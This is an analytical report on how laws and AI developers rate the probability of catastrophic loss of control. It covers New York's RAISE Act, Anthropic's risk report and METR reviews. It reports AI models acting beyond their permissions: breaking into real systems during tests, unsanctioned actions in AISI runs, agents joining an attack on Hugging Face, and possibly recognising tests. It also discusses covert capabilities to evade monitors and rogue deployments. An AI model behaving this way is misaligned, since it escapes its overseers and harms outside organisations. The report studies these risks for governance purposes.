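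The second paragraph is harder to interpret. It ties the probability rating to the amount, type and quality of evidence that the harm will occur. Read charitably, it tells users to base their rating on good evidence and examine its quality closely, but read literally, it gives a low probability to a harm with little evidence behind it. The literal reading would repeat the weakness of Canada's questionnaire, which gives an unknown answer the lowest score. An official who found almost no data on B could rate it "very unlikely" on the literal reading and "unknown" on the charitable one. HUDERIA has no separate confidence rating to show readers the difference.

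The Council of Europe promised to release practical tools in 2025. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement by the Council of the Context Based Risk Analysis (COBRA) Resources* (2025) describes the postponed material as sample questionnaires, a review of potentially problematic uses of AI and detailed guidance on method. Some of it has appeared, and the committee responsible adopted a set of questions, explanations and examples for COBRA in November 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *CAI Concludes with Final Plenary Meeting* (2025).

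The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* (2026), a 62-page book, combines these resources with the methodology. Its table of contents shows three lists of risk factors, a list of areas of concern and a list of sectors, but no scale for probability or severity. HUDERIA defines a risk factor as something that affects the probability of harm, so a user can learn from the risk factor lists what makes a harm more likely, but not whether its probability is nearer 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million.

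For now, each organisation has to devise its own scale. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting were still discussing further components and an online version.

### Catastrophic risk in three state laws

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original Act's threshold for harm was at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced the Act's definition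 of the harm with California's definition of catastrophic risk.

The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people;
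- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property.

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

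The definition in the New York text requires both evading control and meeting the casualty threshold. A model that nobody can shut down but that threatens no serious harm is outside the definition, so the law deals with the ambiguity in "loss of control" by adding a minimum level of damage. Some summaries make the definition look broader. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, lists evading control beside the casualty threshold, as if either were enough.

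Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as generally following the other two laws. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the act's definition also covers a model that evades its developer or user, and the act has the same exclusions. Its casualty and damage thresholds are probably the same too, though B's million deaths would exceed any threshold of that size.

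B clearly meets the requirements for severity and for the model's behaviour. A developer might dispute whether it is a "single incident", since a million deaths could take months and involve many copies of the model, but one escape probably counts as one incident, however long its effects last. The exclusion for risks from lawful federal government activity is a larger gap. If a military agency lost control of a model during a lawful operation, lawyers could argue about whether the danger came from the agency's activity or from the model.

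The laws also treat every toll above 50 alike, much as the top band of a risk matrix does. The duty to assess catastrophic risk applies only to "large" developers, which New York defines as those that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations. A smaller company with an equally capable model must publish basic facts, such as its release date and intended uses, but not a risk assessment. Although revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford the paperwork, it is a poor way to predict whether its model might escape.

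### What "foreseeable" and "material" require

New York's Act defines 16 terms, but not "foreseeable" or "material." The laws are too new for courts to have settled what these words mean.

Lawyers commonly use "foreseeable", the easier word, for events that a reasonable person in the same position could anticipate, even if they are rare. The legislature named evading control in the definition, so a developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have anticipated it. The escapes from testing that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 make that argument even harder.

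The law's threshold is a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which is much easier to support with evidence than a foreseeable risk of a million deaths. A developer could accept that evasion is foreseeable and dismiss a million deaths as "pure conjecture", the phrase in America's 1986 environmental rule, but the risk could still meet that threshold.

Every event that kills a million people also kills more than 50, so a loss of control that passes the legal threshold is at least as likely as B. An expert who puts the annual chance of B at 1 in 10 million might put the annual chance of a loss of control that kills 60 people at 1 in 10,000. The three estimates for B are therefore minimum values for the chance of a loss of control that passes the threshold in these laws.

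"Material" is harder to interpret and has at least three possible readings. It could mean that the probability must be more than trivial, whatever the death toll. It could also mean that probability must be weighed against severity. There is a precedent for this in American securities law: in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about undisclosed merger talks, the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Or "material" could exclude only minor or fanciful harms, in which case a severe harm with a credible cause would always qualify.

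| Reading of "material" | B at 1 in 1,000 a year | B at 1 in 100,000 | B at 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability must be more than trivial | Probably covered | Doubtful | Probably not covered |
| Probability balanced against severity | Covered | Probably covered | Arguable |
| Severe harm with a credible cause | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The entries in the middle row come from comparing B with an accident that kills about 50 people. At a probability of 1 in 10 million a year, B has an expected toll of 0.1 deaths a year, the same as a 1 in 500 annual chance of such an accident. Many people would call that chance material if a factory posed it. At 1 in 100,000, B has the same expected toll as a 1 in 5 annual chance of the accident, and at 1 in 1,000, the same as about 20 such accidents a year.

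The most natural reading seems to be the one that weighs probability and severity together. If severity alone were enough, "material" would add little, because the thresholds already exclude minor harms. If only probability counted, a developer would treat a 1 in 100,000 chance of 51 deaths as no less material than the same chance of a million deaths. But the text rules out neither of these other readings, and a developer that wants to leave B out will prefer the probability-only one.

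A developer can also choose the period over which it measures risk, because the definition doesn't state one. If a company replaces its model every four months and assesses each version separately, an annual risk of 1 in 100,000 becomes 1 in 300,000 per version, although the danger to the public over the year is the same.

The wording is vague, but it is better for B than an alternative New York considered. The earlier RAISE bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum summarises it, required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Read literally, this would have excluded B on all three estimates.

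### Does any of the laws require a probability?

New York requires large developers to publish a framework that covers ten matters, from cybersecurity to the use of outside assessors. None of them is a probability of harm. The closest is a set of thresholds, which can have several tiers under the Act, for deciding whether a model has capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". By the time it releases a model, a developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It can report a result as a capability tier or as "low" instead of giving a probability.

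California requires the same framework and report, according to Morrison Foerster. Lawyers describe thorough assessment and auditing requirements in the Illinois law, but they don't mention a compulsory estimate of probability. These laws therefore fall short of a hybrid format. To decide whether a risk is "material", a developer's staff may have to judge how likely it is, but they don't have to record that judgment.

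Developers also have a legal reason not to set a limit on probability in their frameworks. New York can penalise a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation of the developer's own framework and up to $3 million for each later one. If a framework ruled out releasing any model with an annual chance of catastrophe above 1 in 100,000, the attorney general could try to enforce that limit.

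The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may have a similar effect. It usefully makes an unsupported claim that B has a 1 in 10 million chance legally risky, but a vague claim is harder to prove false than a precise one. The ban exempts statements that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that published the whole range of estimates, with its reasons, would probably qualify for this exemption.

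### Who sees the assessment and who checks it

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | The same, plus a redacted audit report |
| State authorities | Summaries about internal use | Summaries about internal use, normally every three months | Periodic summaries; redacted audit report |
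| Outside check that the law requires | None | None | Annual audit from 2028 |

Lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies to escapes during testing, but New York requires developers to describe how they manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use, which means use inside the company, including before any customer has access. California's summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to CalMatters. New York's go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the public can't obtain them through the state's freedom of information law. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

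Developers can reasonably keep secret any details that would help someone steal or misuse a model, but a bare probability for B would rarely help anyone do that. Even if a developer's staff estimate that probability, outsiders may see only a summary that omits it.

California and New York don't require anyone outside the company to verify the assessment. The law firm Akerman finds that neither state yet has a clear mechanism for checking that developers follow their own frameworks. Illinois's annual audits are meant to fill that gap. They begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer publishes a redacted report and sends it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

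The auditors check whether the developer does what it promised in its framework. If it promised an expert estimate of the chance of losing control, they can check that experts made one and that managers considered it. If it promised only capability tests, it can pass without ever having considered B's probability. Akerman compares the approach to securities law, under which companies disclose information and the public judges it. Illinois does not decide whether a model is safe enough, and none of the three laws sets a level of risk above which a developer must hold a model back.

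The states may learn more about probability from incident reports than from the assessments. In New York, a developer must report within 72 hours if loss of control of a frontier model causes even one death or bodily injury. It must also report if a model deceives the developer to subvert its controls outside a test, and this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". For the second kind of report, staff have to judge whether the risk has increased, which is easier than estimating its absolute level.

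These categories exclude some useful warnings. A developer would not have to report a model that openly copied itself to another company's computers without deceiving or injuring anyone, unless the damage was itself catastrophic. From January 2028, New York's office must publish anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. These could help researchers estimate how often the early stages of B occur, but they could omit harmless escapes like this one.

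## What developers report about the likelihood of losing control

The EU's Code lets developers estimate a risk in words, and the three state laws don't clearly require an estimate at all, so each company decides how to express the chance of losing control of its models. In a 186-page assessment published in August 2026, Anthropic rated the danger closest to Harm B, the loss of control that kills a million people, as "low".

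### How Anthropic arrived at "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had by 15 July 2026, including Model 2, which it uses only internally. The relevant chapter is about "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Roughly, a model is misaligned if its internal processing serves something that a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical, illegal or contrary to the company's written principles. Anthropic describes eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe, including a model sabotaging safety research, copying itself to outside computers, or undermining decisions in a major government.

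Anthropic gives a rating of "low" to the total catastrophic harm it expects from misaligned processing with safeguards in place. The rating therefore combines probability and severity, like the "moderate" that a developer could write under the EU's Code. A reader can't tell from it which of the three expert estimates for B the company would accept.

Anthropic divides most of this harm into three kinds of misalignment and breaks each into three factors:

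expected harm = Σ *P*(misalignment occurs) × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about its occurrence or harm | Will safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known already | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, and present across many situations | Very unlikely to exist in a severe form | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, and present only in particular situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

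The formula requires numbers, but Anthropic states all of these claims in words, which people interpret very differently. "Very unlikely" means 0 to 10% on the scale used by the UN's climate panel, but 5% to 20% in an American intelligence directive. In the middle row, a reader who puts "very unlikely" at 5% and "somewhat likely" at 60% gets a 2% chance of severe misalignment that nobody mitigates. A reader who keeps the 60% but takes "very unlikely" to mean 0.01% gets 1 in 25,000. Neither figure is the chance of B, which also requires a million deaths.

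The argument depends mostly on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to undermine oversight on purpose without leaving signs that Anthropic would detect. If this claim is right, the absence of such signs is good evidence that the models have no severe misalignment, but otherwise the models could be hiding the problem. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail along with this one. Because the factors in the formula could fail for the same reason, simply multiplying them would make the total too small.

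Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but doubts that Anthropic would notice if it weren't. The company's models had unintended internet access in about 141,000 test runs and broke into real systems in three of them, and Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. He also rejects Claim 7, that the eight pathways are a sufficient guide to the danger, because ruling out eight dangers a company has thought of is weak evidence about the ones it hasn't thought of. The analysis also focuses on models that do harm intentionally, and Mowshowitz thinks a model could do similar damage as a side effect of pursuing an ordinary task.

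Anthropic does make some allowance for being wrong. It concludes that its claims support a rating of "very low" for the eight pathways, and then raises the rating to "low" because its uncertainty has grown. This works like a safety margin, though nobody can tell how wide it is. The company's earlier ratings have the same problem:

- In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".
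- On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary of its system card for Mythos 5, a technical report on the model. The summary had described the alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section had "very low".
- In August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company moved from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

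The August change could mean that the risk doubled or that it rose a hundredfold. If the June mistake had been between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, somebody would probably have spotted it sooner.

### A rating that may be right for other reasons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this chapter in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

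That last point matters most for the probability, because an assessment that would return "low" whether the danger was small or large gives its reader almost no information. In an invented example, 10% of models like this one have a serious hidden misalignment, and the assessment clears 99% of the sound ones. If it also clears half of the misaligned ones, a model that passes still has about a 5% chance of being misaligned, compared with about 0.6% if it clears only one misaligned model in twenty.

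The risk also depends on how capable the model is. Suppose a misaligned model of today's ability has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing B within a year. The overall chance is then about 1 in 1.9 million with the poor assessment and 1 in 18 million with the good one, and "low" is a fair description of both. If a more capable successor raises the 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the overall chance within a year rises to about 1 in 1,900 with the poor assessment and 1 in 18,000 with the good one. The poor assessment did little harm while the models were weak, and it may even have earned a good reputation because its ratings kept turning out to be right.

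METR's earlier reviews were also mixed. In a March review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but suspected that some misbehaviour had gone undetected. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined a different danger in the February report, that AI might take over research. It found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

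The October review is fairly thin evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions. Examples in the internal version led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who reads only the published report therefore has reason to trust it less.

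Anthropic had to revise its February assessment of biological weapons risk because one of its premises was false. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to stop the company's models helping with biological weapons failed to run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, and that nobody noticed for eleven months. Although the lapse did not involve loss of control, it suggests that the chance of a flaw in the argument behind a risk rating is well above 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues say an assessor should add that chance to any very low estimate.

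### Capability tiers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind built their 2025 frameworks around capability tiers. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework set two tiers, "High" and "Critical", for each of three categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so B would easily qualify. But loss of control wasn't one of the three categories. OpenAI listed self-replication and undermining safeguards under "research categories", which had no tiers.

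Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covered loss of control more directly than OpenAI's framework did. It called its tiers "critical capability levels" and took an exploratory approach to misalignment, based on whether a model could reason about its situation well enough to undermine human control. Neither company set a maximum annual probability of catastrophe in these editions. For the likelihood of losing control, Anthropic gave a verbal rating, Google DeepMind used an exploratory tier, and OpenAI mostly left the subject for further study.

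People can still disagree about whether a model has reached a tier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from automated research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for that danger.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, comes closest to a comparison on equal terms. METR asked whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a model runs inside the company without its developers' knowledge or permission. In a progress report, METR (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal one. "Plausibly" is no more precise than "low", but it describes a specific event that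 researchers can look for and that comes much earlier on the path to B.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

Since then, models have acted against their operators' intentions outside the laboratory. The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face. Joe Benton writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part. If the agents' behaviour had a common cause, an assessor should count one failure rather than hundreds.

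Anthropic's disclosures include denominators, so readers can calculate rates. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four intrusions into other organisations' systems during security tests, one more than the company first announced. Staff discovered the fourth in August, when they found transcripts that their first search had missed. They then searched a much larger set and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses tests of Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

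| Event | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nine runs with unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations | 43 AISI test runs | About 1 in 5 |
| Three intrusions | Roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet | About 1 in 47,000 |
| Four intrusions | Roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds | About 1 in 120 million |

The first rate is about 25 million times the last, though the events and conditions differ somewhat. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards that come with Anthropic's general releases. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone, so the last rate is nearly meaningless as a measure of its tendencies. Yet a company could truthfully publish any of the three rates, and choosing the last would be what Gasiola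 and colleagues call "risk hacking".

None of these rates is a chance of catastrophe. To get from one to the other, an assessor has to multiply the number of incidents by the chance that one of them escalates. American nuclear regulators analyse near misses at power plants in much this way. Suppose ten comparable AI incidents happen each year:

| Chance that an incident escalates to a million deaths | Annual probability of B |
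|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million |

The three experts could agree on the number of incidents and still give estimates that differ by a factor of ten thousand, because they disagree only about how likely an incident is to escalate. An expert whose low estimate depended on models never attacking anyone without permission should raise it after these incidents, but one who expected such attacks and thought people would always contain them doesn't necessarily have to.

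The reported incidents provide some evidence about the intermediate step, in which operators notice and respond. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January, and nobody identified it until August. The seven-month delay was harmless in this case, but it weakens any argument that monitoring would catch a model before it did worse. It also means that the incident counts are minimums, since other incidents may remain undetected.

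How much the incidents should raise an estimate depends partly on their cause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Anthropic, in a letter to Congress, attributed them to a misconfigured test environment "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later retreated from that explanation, and by the end of August its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Engineers can fix a misconfiguration, but the alignment problems could reappear wherever the company uses the model, so they are much more relevant to B.

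Better behaviour in newer models is also hard to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested. Improved training would mean the risk has fallen, but if the models recognised the tests, the tests have become less informative and the risk may not have changed.

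### Who gains from a low rating

Developers have an incentive to rate their own models' risk as "low", because a "high" rating gives regulators and customers a reason to object to the release. This incentive can bias the rating even if nobody lies, since an assessor who makes a dozen reasonable judgement calls can lean slightly the same way in each. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He says Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck.

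The same pressure can affect the thresholds. In its August report, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons, then assessed its models against the new versions. Developers can have good reasons to make such changes, since early thresholds were often vague. Mowshowitz finds the new wording of the research threshold acceptable, but he expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, any frontier developer will change the threshold or find a way around it.

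However, Anthropic raised its own misalignment rating, published the account of its missing filters, and disclosed the existence of Model 2. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, credits the company with voluntarily revealing alarming information. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argues that its commercially costly safety measures far outweigh its mistakes, though he concedes that it could have handled the letter to Congress better. This record makes deliberate concealment less likely, but it is weaker evidence against honest optimism, because an optimistic company could still publish its errors once it found them.

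Outside pressure can help bring out facts, but a legislator cannot check a rating of "low" by letter. Rep. Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully answered whether the three incidents it first disclosed were the only ones; there were in fact others. Until recently, outside evaluators also depended heavily on the companies. When METR assessed another model, Mythos 5.1, for its ability to do AI research, it relied mainly on information that Anthropic supplied. METR (2026) discloses that the work was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

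### What embedded assessors can check

The companies have since begun letting outside assessors work on their premises. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports that six METR staff have had almost the same access to Anthropic's internal tools since October as the company's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto their risk analyses. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

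This access could answer some of the questions that Anthropic's report left open. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a four-month project at OpenAI in which six evaluators will investigate:

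- whether training rewards models for subverting control;
- whether tests can bring such behaviour out;
- whether it happens during internal use;
- whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

The last of these is close to the premise on which Anthropic's rating depends. Assessors with enough access could also plant known examples of misbehaviour among ordinary records and count how many the company's monitors flag. They could then measure the miss rate instead of guessing it, a guess that made a tenfold difference in the invented example above. The measurement would cover only the kinds of misbehaviour they had thought to plant.

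OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but the company's arrangements are narrower. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six-week pilot is not comparable to such access. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for further access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

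The most damaging restriction for B is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will therefore learn nothing from Transluce about the models for which outside evidence on loss of control is scarcest.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern if faster progress is itself dangerous. METR could still say where its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers get a second opinion from evaluators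 who have much less to gain than Anthropic from a low risk rating, but they have to take most of the reasoning on trust.

Assessors also need something definite to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims about loss of control. They could test a claim that monitors catch at least 90% of planted misbehaviour, or that staff review every alert within a day. "Expected harm is low" would be much harder to test, because a developer could defend it whether the annual probability of losing control was 1 in 10 million or, if the developer was optimistic enough about everything else, 1 in 1,000.
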